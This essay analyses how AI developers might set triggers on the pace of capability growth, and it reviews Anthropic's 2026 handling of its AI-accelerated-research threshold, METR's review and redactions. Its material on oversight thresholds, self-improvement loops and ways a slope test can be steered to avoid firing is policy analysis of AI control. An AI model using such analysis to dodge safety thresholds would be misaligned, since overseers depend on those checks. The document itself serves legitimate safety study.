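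A level trigger at 6 hours does not have this problem. The fourth model is the first to pass it, whether we express the threshold as 6 hours, 360 minutes or a logarithm. The same is true of any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI can settle which scale is right. To say that progress has sped up, we need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. He thinks we can use benchmarks to judge roughly which of two models is better, but not by how much. If time horizon in minutes were such a scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes in the revised figures) to Claude Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything in the history of computing up to Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

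The ECI's units also depend on an assumption about how benchmark scores rise with capability. Under its S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. Other curves fit about as well. Ho and colleagues tried one with a straight middle and flat ends, and it explained 87% of the variation in scores, against 86% for the ECI's curve.

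Lewis considers the shape of the curve a fairly minor problem and is more worried that the tests changed at the same time as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. He estimates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks do, so an index built from them could rise faster even if the underlying ability didn't. METR's task set similarly combines very short tasks with longer ones that have many steps, so the two measures could share the same distortion. He says the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

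In practice, a planner needs to know whether forecasts based on the old trend will be too slow, not what a unit of intelligence is. The most useful scale for that is the one on which past progress is closest to a straight line. If the old trend predicted a 32-hour horizon in March and a model reaches it the previous December, the forecast was three months late on any scale. This argument doesn't resolve Lewis's worry about changing tests, but it is a reason to measure progress in doublings rather than hours.

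It may be better to word a rate trigger as two levels and a time limit. For example, an organisation could promise to act if the best time horizon goes from 16 to 32 hours in less than three months. Rescaling the capability measure doesn't affect this trigger, because it depends only on when the two levels are crossed. Someone still has to choose the levels, and the crossing dates are uncertain, but everyone can see which levels were chosen. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking particular milestones instead of collapsing them into one number.

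### How long it takes to be sure

The usual way to estimate a pace is to fit a straight line to several readings. Suppose there are *n* readings at equal intervals of Δ, each with an independent error of σ. The squared distances of the dates from their average add up to Δ²*n*(*n*² − 1)/12, and dividing σ² by this sum gives the variance of the slope. So

standard error of the slope = σ × √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1))) / Δ

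Suppose we read an index every two months, with a standard error of 2 points per reading, and we know that the past rate was 15 points a year. That error is realistic, since one Epoch AI table gives intervals 6 to 8 points wide for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which would correspond to standard errors of about 2 points if they are 90% intervals. With four readings, the standard error of the slope is 2 × √0.2 ÷ (1/6), or 5.4 points a year. Doubling the rate would add 15 points a year, or 2.8 standard errors.

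| Readings | Time they span | Standard error, points a year | Doubled pace stands out by | 30% faster pace stands out by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 8.5 | 1.8 standard errors | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 months | 5.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 8 months | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 12 months | 2.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 16 months | 1.5 | 9.7 | 2.9 |

One reading is enough to place a model's level to within 2 points, or about seven weeks of progress, but a change in pace takes longer to detect. A doubling of the pace takes half a year to show clearly. A 30% speed-up takes a year to reach 2 standard errors and about sixteen months to show as clearly as a doubling does after six. Extra readings improve the estimate quickly because they both average out the errors and lengthen the period measured. Going from four readings to eight cuts the standard error of the estimated pace by almost two-thirds.

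The trigger's threshold matters as much as how long someone waits. A trigger set at twice the old pace will miss half of all real doublings, because half the estimates will be too low. A trigger set at 1.5 times the old pace, checked on four readings, will miss only 8% of doublings. But it will also fire 8% of the time when nothing has changed, so a company that repeats the check every two months has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

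The table also favors rate triggers by assuming that we know the old pace. If a company has to estimate the old pace from another four readings, the standard error of the difference between the old and new paces is √2 times as large, and a doubling is only 2 standard errors. Capability is hardest to estimate for old models. Epoch's interval for the original GPT-4 runs from 114.6 to 132.7, which is more than a year of progress at today's pace.

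### A single jump can pass for a new pace

A *level shift* is a one-time jump after which progress continues at the old rate. Suppose the ECI rises at 15 points a year and then gains an extra 6 points at once from an invention that nobody can repeat. Someone who fits a line to the last four readings will estimate 26 points a year at the first reading after the jump, 29 at the second and 26 at the third. At the fourth, all the readings in the fit come after the jump, so the estimate returns to 15. For about half a year, the jump looks much like a doubling of the pace.

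A jump of 6 points shortens the warning by about five months once, while a doubled pace keeps shortening it. After six months, the jump has added 6 extra points to the index and the doubled pace a similar 7.5, but after a year the doubled pace has added 15. Telling them apart requires estimating the slope from readings taken after the jump, which again means waiting six months or more. A level trigger avoids this wait, because a jump that takes capability over the line trips it at the next reading, whatever happens to the pace afterwards.

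The arrival of reasoning models seems to have brought both a jump in capability and faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

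A change in how often companies release models can also look like a change in the rate of progress. If capability rises at 15 points a year and a new model comes out every six months, the best public model is on average almost 4 points behind the best model in the laboratory. With monthly releases, it is less than 1 point behind. Switching from six-monthly to monthly releases therefore narrows the gap by about 3 points, even though progress in the laboratory has not sped up. Epoch AI repeated its analysis on data that accounted for this and reached the same broad conclusions.

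### Tests of an alarm for acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could serve as an alarm for faster AI progress. They simulated histories of AI progress in which capability rose in a straight line until a known date and then rose faster, for example at twice the rate. They turned these histories into benchmark scores with random noise and gave their program only the scores. The program estimated the underlying capabilities, found the most likely date for a change of pace and compared the slopes before and after it. It raised an alarm if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a set threshold.

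With moderate noise, the program detected a doubled pace within two or three months when all models sped up. That is faster than the six months in the table above, but the program also had more data. The example settings had 600 models over ten years, or five a month, whereas record-setting models arrive every seven or eight weeks. Noise had the largest effect, with an eightfold increase making detection take about four times as long on average. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of models sped up. Surprisingly, it made little difference whether the pace doubled or rose eightfold.

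But the program often raised false alarms. In histories with no change of pace, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the true chance of a doubling in some period is 10% and the program never misses one. If it also raises an alarm in 38% of periods without a doubling, only about 23% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using the program to decide what to investigate, and they call for better statistical methods. Epoch AI adds on its page about the index that real accelerations may be gradual, while the program assumes the pace changes on a single date.

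They also ran the program on real data, and it found a break in April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. This was just short of the 2 needed to trigger their alarm. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that capability rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, but warns that ECI estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

There are now several estimates of how much AI progress sped up that year.

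| Measure | Date of the change | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| METR's time horizon, if doubling times fell from 7 to 4 months | 2024 | 1.75 |
| ECI frontier, according to Epoch AI | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Capability estimates of Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| ECI frontier since September 2024, against non-reasoning models | September 2024 | 2.3 |
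| WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks | none found | 1 |

The result in the last row may be due to the test's design or to limited data. Epoch AI notes that WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training hasn't focused on, and that there is only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The other measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and training is easiest, so the pace of progress may have doubled only in those fields.

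Most people who follow the field accept that something changed in 2024, and the evidence is fairly good. But a trigger at a slope ratio of 1.5 would have fired on most of these measures, while a trigger at 2 would have fired on only one. The date of the change also varies by six months. This is also a judgement in hindsight, since Ho and colleagues published their result in December 2025, twenty months after the break it describes, although nobody could have used the index much sooner because it was new.

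A company that sets a rate trigger on a public index also has to plan for changes to the index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the ECI moved to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026. A slope calculated from scores on both sides of the change could show an acceleration caused only by the new method. The company would have to recalculate the whole series, including the old pace, each time the method changes.

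### Does the speed add anything to the level?

Doctors have tested triggers on the rate of change with far more data than anyone has on AI. Prostate cancer often raises the amount of a protein called PSA in the blood, but so do harmless conditions. In 1992 Ballentine Carter and colleagues suggested that the speed of the rise would help distinguish cancer from these conditions. The idea is appealing because tumours grow. American guidelines later advised doctors to consider a biopsy for men whose PSA was rising by more than 0.35 nanograms per millilitre a year, even if the level was low.

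Andrew Vickers and colleagues tested this advice in 2011 on 5,519 men from a large prevention trial. The trial had offered the men a biopsy at the end whatever their PSA, so the researchers could also count cancers in men whom a doctor would not normally have examined. Adding the speed of PSA change to a prediction based on the PSA level and other standard information raised its accuracy from 0.702 to 0.709, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Acting on speed alone would have meant a biopsy for nearly one man in seven who had no other reason to have one. Lowering the cut point for the PSA level instead, with the same rate of false alarms, found 41% of the aggressive cancers, compared with 25% using speed.

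The speed adds so little partly because PSA varies from one blood test to the next, which makes a slope very noisy. A high level is also evidence of past growth, so a doctor who knows the level already has most of the information the speed could provide. Both points apply to AI. To find out whether a new model can help someone make a weapon, a company should test the model, and knowing how fast its predecessors improved will add little.

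However, a rate trigger is usually meant to estimate how much time is left, and the medical evidence for that use is more encouraging. When PSA returns after surgery to remove the prostate, doctors know that some cancer remains. Stephen Freedland and colleagues showed in 2005 that the time PSA takes to double strongly predicts whether the patient will die of the disease.

### A rate trigger with a long record

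Economists have a rate trigger for detecting recessions that works well. In 2019 Claudia Sahm, then at the US Federal Reserve, wanted the government to send people money automatically at the start of a recession, without waiting for Congress to agree that one had begun. She proposed starting the payments when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. On past data, this rule would have fired near the start of every US recession since 1970.

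The Sahm rule fired again in July 2024. Unemployment had averaged 4.13% over three months (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%), which was 0.53 points above the lowest three-month average of the previous year, 3.6%. But no recession followed that summer, and within a few months the gap had fallen below the half-point threshold. Sahm said at the time that she didn't think the country was in recession. Unemployment normally rises because employers lay people off, and those people then spend less, which leads to more layoffs. In 2024, much of the rise came from people who had just started looking for work, including many immigrants.

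The same rise in an AI index can come from AI that improves itself, a single invention, larger budgets or new benchmarks, and only some of these are likely to continue. Looking into the cause before acting would prevent some false alarms, but it would also lose the speed that makes an automatic trigger attractive.

Sahm's rule has two advantages that an AI trigger lacks. The statistics agency measures unemployment every month in much the same way, and economists could check the rule against many recessions. AI has only one well-studied acceleration, in 2024, which is not enough to calibrate a trigger. Sahm's proposed response, sending out payments, also suited a signal that is sometimes wrong. If the government had sent payments in August 2024, it would have wasted money, but it could have stopped the next round.

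### Triggers that fire after every so much progress

Increment triggers avoid some of these difficulties. A trigger set to fire at every 7-point rise in ECI fires about every six months if scores rise 14 points a year, and about every three months if they rise 28. Unlike a rate trigger, it keeps firing when progress is steady, and it fires more often when progress speeds up, which a fixed calendar doesn't. Like a rate trigger, it doesn't require agreement on what level of capability is dangerous.

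The best-known example is the rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) of re-testing after six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic used the six-month limit to account for accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, because it had no metric for their effect. Below both limits, no further testing was necessary unless the official responsible for the policy ordered it.

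The comparison was with the last model that Anthropic had fully assessed, not necessarily the most recent one. If each release had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step would reach the limit, but the fourth release would have about five times the compute of the last assessed model and would trigger a new assessment. A company therefore can't avoid the rule by releasing many small upgrades.

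The increment that fires the trigger must be large enough to stand out from noise. If two readings each have a standard error of 2 points, their difference has a standard error of 2.8, so a 7-point gain is 2.5 standard errors but a 3-point gain is only about 1.1. Mistakes do less harm here, though, because a trigger that fires two months early just means the company runs its tests two months early. The choice of scale still matters, since someone has to decide whether a fourfold increase in compute means as much for a large model as for a small one.

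The main weakness of increment triggers is that the obvious response to one is to test again, and testing isn't a safeguard. The company still needs a standard for deciding whether the result is acceptable, which usually means a level. Increment triggers therefore work best for scheduling the tests that check a level trigger. As with calendar-based testing, the level then has to be set lower to allow for capability gains between tests, in this case by up to 7 points.

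### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026 Anthropic announced an increment trigger with a different response. For the first 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve later models. Business Standard describes the wait as an experimental company measure, not an industry rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same essay and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

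The wait limits how fast AI can improve itself. Each cycle, in which one model helps build the next, must take at least 14 days, so a company that follows the rule can complete at most 26 cycles a year. Cycles currently take much longer than 14 days, so the limit would constrain companies only if progress became far faster.

Before then, the wait means researchers work with slightly older tools. At 14 ECI points a year, a 14-day delay puts them about half a point behind. If each point makes research 9% more productive, the figure Cunningham and colleagues got from Anthropic's own reports, the delay makes research about 5% less productive. A 60-day delay would make it 18% less productive, and a 90-day delay 26%. These numbers are rough because nobody knows the true gain per point and the wait applies only to research on AI.

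The 14-day delay will probably slow Anthropic very little for now, but the same delay has a larger effect as progress speeds up. At 28 points a year, it puts researchers a full point behind and slows them by about 9%. The slowdown increases without anyone having to decide that the pace has changed, so nobody needs to estimate slopes.

It also gives people time to examine a model before the model starts work on its successor. A METR evaluation takes at least about 14 days, so in that time testers could produce a first result but would have little time to follow it up. A period of 60 to 90 days would be much more useful. The rule requires someone to judge which models advance the frontier and when training has ended. A company in a hurry could argue that a model is only a minor update. Anthropic's older rule, which compared a new model with the last one fully assessed, would help here too.

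### Using level and rate together

The simplest ways to combine a level trigger with a rate trigger both have drawbacks. If a company acts only when both fire, it will never act on steady progress. If it acts when either fires, it will get false alarms from both, mostly from the rate trigger.

A better combination follows from the reason for watching the pace in the first place, which is that it changes how early the response has to start. The company should act when

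present level + pace × lead time + margin for error ≥ danger point

This is the earlier formula for the cut point, rearranged to show how much weight to give the pace. For a company that needs nine months to respond, each extra point per year counts for three-quarters of a point of capability. For a company that can respond in a month, it counts for only one-twelfth of a point, so the company can nearly ignore the pace.

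Noise in the estimated slope makes the result noisy too. If a company fits a trend line to four readings with errors of 2 points and extends it nine months ahead, the forecast has a standard error of about 5.5 points. With seven readings over a year, the error falls to about 3. If the company moved its trigger line with every new estimate of the pace, the trigger line would jump by several points between one model and the next and lose the main advantage of being fixed. Using the long-run pace makes more sense until there is fairly strong evidence that the pace has changed. Because acting too late usually does more harm than acting too early, the company should also require less evidence to lower the trigger line than to raise it.

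This approach needs an estimate of the danger point, so it loses the advantage of not requiring agreement on one. People who can't agree can still use a rate trigger alone if the response it requires is modest. When the pace appears to have risen by half, the company would have to investigate the cause, test more often and recalculate its lines. These steps are cheap and easy to undo, so a false alarm every year or two would be tolerable. Expensive safeguards would still depend on the level of capability, since the company can learn more about the level than the rate from one good measurement.

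## Anthropic's test for a doubled pace of progress

Besides scheduling tests, Anthropic has used a rate trigger in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for progress to double in speed. In April 2026 the company measured a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3 and decided that it did not count toward the threshold. In November it declared the threshold met, although METR had just put the ratio at 1.9.

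### How the threshold changed

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would strengthen security if AI reached either of two levels of research ability. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes them as fully automating the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher and making AI scale up too quickly. The policy defined "too quickly" as a 1,000-fold increase, observed or projected, in the effective compute of the world's leading model within one year. That is roughly two years of growth at the earlier pace, since Anthropic estimated that this compute had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024, and 35² is roughly 1,000.

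By April 2026 the threshold was about progress in general, and Anthropic summarised it as compressing two years of progress into one. The company then revised it again, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the policy changes since the previous report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, an article in the newsletter Future Shock, sets out the current version. Anthropic can meet the threshold in either of two ways:

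- its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost; or
- it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the speed-up.

Replacing the whole research staff is a much higher bar than automating an entry-level job. Anthropic had said in February that it was getting hard to rule out that its models had crossed its research threshold, so raising the threshold deserves some suspicion. But the pace of progress could double long before AI could replace the whole staff.

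Anthropic compares the current pace of progress both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. A slow year beforehand therefore shouldn't be enough to make the current pace count as doubled. To meet the test, continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic cares about the cause of a doubling because a company that doubles its pace by doubling its research staff has to keep hiring to accelerate further, whereas a doubling caused by better models may be the start of a self-improvement loop. But the company's safeguards have to be ready just as soon in either case, so requiring that AI caused the doubling makes the trigger a poor measure of how much time is left to prepare them.

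### The tests that models outgrew

Anthropic used to judge models' research ability mainly by giving them research tasks, such as making a training program run faster. This worked while models failed the tasks, because a model that can't do a day's research engineering is unlikely to double the pace of a whole company. By late 2025, Anthropic's models were close to the top scores on all of these tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed two of three tasks that would take a human expert more than 40 hours.

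Passing such a test is weak evidence that a company is moving twice as fast. The tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, but researchers also have to choose which problem to work on and notice when a result makes no sense. Once the models passed, the scores were no longer useful for the decision, and Anthropic had to rely more on staff surveys and the overall trend in capability.

The surveys were a weak replacement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey had too few participants and its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation.

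### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

To look for a change in the trend, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its models' AECI scores, one for models before a chosen breakpoint date and one for models after it. With Mythos Preview included, the second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on the breakpoint.

An example shows why the breakpoint can matter so much. Suppose an index has risen by exactly 15 points a year, with a new model every two months, and the latest model scores 5 points above that trend.

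| Models in the later line | Slope of the later line, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| last 2 | 45 | 3.0 |
| last 3 | 30 | 2.0 |
| last 4 | 24 | 1.6 |
| last 5 | 21 | 1.4 |

All four ratios describe the same data, and all of the apparent acceleration comes from one model. Someone could avoid a trigger at 2 by choosing an earlier breakpoint, or set it off by choosing a later one. A company could prevent this by fixing the breakpoint, or a rule for finding it, before it sees the new model's score.

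Even so, nearly all of Anthropic's range was above 2. Anthropic accepted that the gains exceeded the previous trend but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it traced them to causes other than AI-accelerated research. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Anthropic also remarked that the slope ratio describes models already built, while the threshold concerns AI's future effect on research. This is a fair objection to using the ratio alone, but it also weakens the argument about causes. Even if people were responsible for every improvement in Mythos Preview, the model could still speed up work on its successors. It had been available inside the company since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and any effect it had on research would appear only in later models.

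### Why four times the productivity is not twice the progress

Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company held that this implied less than a doubling of the pace of progress, because progress depends on more than each person's output.

*My picture of the present in AI*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, explains the gap with more modest figures. Greenblatt estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of researchers' work, and developing better algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

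A rough formula captures most of this:

pace = (1 − *a*) + *a* × *P*^*b*

where *P* is how many times as productive people have become, *a* is the share of progress that comes from better algorithms, and *b* describes how strongly algorithmic research depends on people's work rather than computing power. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0.5, Greenblatt's speed-up of 1.6 gives a pace of about 1.2, which matches his own estimate.

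| Reported gain in productivity | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times (Greenblatt's estimate for engineering) | 1.2 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic staff, April 2026) | 1.7 times |
| 6 times (Anthropic staff with Claude Mythos 5) | 2.0 times |
| 12 times (Anthropic staff, October 2026) | 2.7 times |

So Anthropic's conclusion in April was reasonable, and it would have been stronger if staff were exaggerating their productivity gains. But the margin was small. With these values, a roughly sixfold gain would double the pace of progress, and staff reported a gain of about that size a few months later. The Indian Express says that the twelvefold gain in October was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5.

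Nobody knows the value of *b*, and small changes to it change the estimated pace a lot. If *b* were one-third, even a twelvefold gain would give a pace of only 1.9. The October figure also came from informal polls. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that staff voted in them with emoji reactions on Slack. METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

### A step or a steeper slope?

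Readers outside Anthropic disagreed about the jump. One reading was that the company had made more than eight months of progress in the two months after Claude Opus 4.6. At that pace, METR's time horizon would have risen from 12 hours to 87. METR's later estimate for Mythos Preview was only about 17 hours, so the extrapolation was probably too high, even allowing for METR's wide error bars.

A less dramatic explanation was that Mythos Preview was a bigger model. Leaked information suggested that it belonged to a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models. If so, its score might include a one-time gain from extra training compute, and later models would return to a slower pace. Anthropic might also have worked harder on the kinds of task its own index measures, which would make the jump look larger on the AECI than on Epoch's public version.

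The next results made Mythos Preview look more like a one-time gain than the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend, and in September Anthropic judged that the ability of Claude Mythos 5.1 to accelerate its research was "in line with current trends".

Estimates of the acceleration then rose through the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in late September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the figure in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR estimated 1.9 because it also had scores from newer, unreleased models.

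METR had spent 11 weeks, until 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal data, and had conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend more plausible, because scores wouldn't keep moving further above the old trend line after an isolated jump. The September reading, though sensible given the public evidence, was therefore probably wrong. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

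The estimate of 1.9 is still less certain than its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. Brinsa explains that the interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

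The evidence on the policy's other conditions was mixed too.

| What the policy asks | What METR found in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Twice the baseline pace | about 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 |
| AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part | about 80% of the current acceleration, with much uncertainty |
| Further acceleration likely if the trend continues | no major bottleneck visible for the next 12 months, but low confidence |

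METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it had to rely on judgement to assess other possible causes. One researcher said that people now try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR concluded that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had since become the main cause.

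The policy's wording affects where the threshold falls. If the total pace is 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has added 0.72 to a baseline of 1. At the same share, the total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a substantial part of the cause, so a total of 2 would be enough. Someone who remembered the rule as "AI doubles the pace" could honestly disagree with someone who had read the full text about whether the threshold had been met.

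### Below two in public, just below two in private

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less confident in a private version that METR was able to read. Its central estimate there was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2.

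METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", since the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than any error in the data. Saying that the pace had not doubled was consistent with the central estimate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

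METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold". Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

A finding of "plausible" is enough to require action under a rule-out standard but not under a rule-in standard. METR's November estimate would also require action only under a rule-out standard. If the interval around 1.9 reflects a roughly bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio was above 2 was about 40%, even before allowing for the other sources of error.

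Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR chose its own methods and conclusions and could describe where a redaction mattered, but it could not publish the redacted material. It acknowledged that readers would have to trust its judgement much more than was ideal. It also had not asked to try the unreleased models itself.

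Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

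This argument is plausible for a training method that a rival could copy, but weaker for a slope ratio or the company's probability that it has crossed its own line, since a rival couldn't learn how to do anything from either number. A company could keep its methods secret and still publish its central estimate, its range and the direction in which it expects to be wrong. Zvi goes further and suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report.

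METR's access was still valuable, because without it the public would have had only the August wording and a series of released models in which the acceleration was hard to see. But a review by one trusted evaluator is a limited substitute for letting competing experts examine the evidence, especially when the people who have seen it disagree about what it means. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing the report's official conclusion, read the report together with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

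### The declaration of November 2026

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced its change of position in its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a company and its risks. It filed the first public version on 26 October and an amended one on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In the November amendment, Zinner reports, it added that this had already occurred. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the same amendment warned that Anthropic might imminently meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which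 summarises a TechCrunch report, notes that the company had not yet identified any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The amendment also contained more striking figures than the slope ratio of 1.9. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added in September, and the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. But longer programs aren't necessarily better, and much of the code may have been for products rather than research. Code per engineer rose by a factor of more than 45 and the pace of progress by only about two, which is a good reason not to use the amount of code as a rate trigger.

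On 10 November, Anthropic filed a second amendment. In the passage Zinner quotes, the company said it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it contrasted with what it had observed from current models. The sentence saying it had not designated any current model was gone.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 one day earlier (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In the accompanying system card, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model did not seem close to being able to replace the research staff.

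In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected strongly to this assessment because only a few days earlier METR had estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. His objection is reasonable, but METR's estimate described a series of models, including unreleased ones, not Mythos 5.2 specifically.

The two statements can both be true. Asking whether Mythos 5.2 has doubled the pace of progress is slightly odd, because a single model doesn't have a pace. Anthropic could believe that its models up to Mythos 5.2 had not quite shown a doubling and that the next ones would. Even so, it is confusing for a company to give investors and users such different headlines within two days. The difference in audience may partly explain this. A company can get into legal trouble for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, so if there is much doubt, it has a reason to say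 there that the threshold has been met. It also benefits if investors believe its technology is improving quickly.

### Is it reasonable to declare a crossing by forecast?

A good argument for doing so is that the policy defines a doubling as two years' progress in one year, which nobody can observe until the year is over. By the time METR estimated that Anthropic had made roughly two years' progress since October 2025, it was too late for most of the warning the threshold might have given. Anthropic explained that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

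The forecast also required little extrapolation. From a slope ratio of 1.9, a further rise of about 5% would bring the ratio to 2. If each new model makes research a little faster, a company in that position would need a reason not to expect a doubling.

Anthropic's reasoning in November is consistent with what it said in April, that the slope ratio measures past progress while the threshold concerns future progress. In April this was a reason not to act on a ratio that was mostly above 2, and in November it was a reason to act on one slightly below 2. Both decisions can be right, because by November there was more evidence that AI was responsible and that the faster trend would last. But if a rule allows either decision, the outcome depends heavily on who makes the forecast.

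The weakness is that others can't tell what the forecast was. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Because of the redactions, METR could not describe some of the evidence, including forecasts of future models' results. The policy also seems to leave open how confident Anthropic has to be before it "expects" something. A forecast could be 51% or 95% likely, and it could concern the next two months or the next two years.

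A useful declaration would have been a testable prediction, such as a 70% chance that the AECI would rise by at least 28 points over the following 12 months. If Anthropic published several such forecasts, outsiders could eventually judge whether it tends to declare crossings too early or too late. Anthropic could publish them without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

### What followed

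Anthropic did not announce a pause or new safeguards with the declaration. It said it was still assessing the data, was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy sets out goals for this situation. Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also aims to do ambitious security research, check its models' alignment systematically, and find more ways around its safeguards through internal testing than outside bug hunters do.

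Other changes came at about the same time, but saying that the declaration caused them would be a guess. McCandlish had promised a report on Anthropic's position under the policy, along with new safety and security measures, on 5 November, before the second amendment. The company had also told investors on 2 November that it was considering changing the policy to keep humans in charge of developing its most advanced models. The 14-day wait, also announced in November, addresses the same danger but came with Amodei's wider proposal for a speed limit.

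The declaration might have one firmer consequence, since a heavily redacted report on a model beyond the threshold needs outside review. Anthropic's reports are heavily redacted, so whether they need review depends on whether any of its models counts as beyond the threshold. If the company has met the threshold only because of models it expects to build, a literal reader could say that none of them does yet. Anthropic would then have declared the crossing early enough to be useful, but the outside review that should come with the declaration would not be required until a model had actually crossed.
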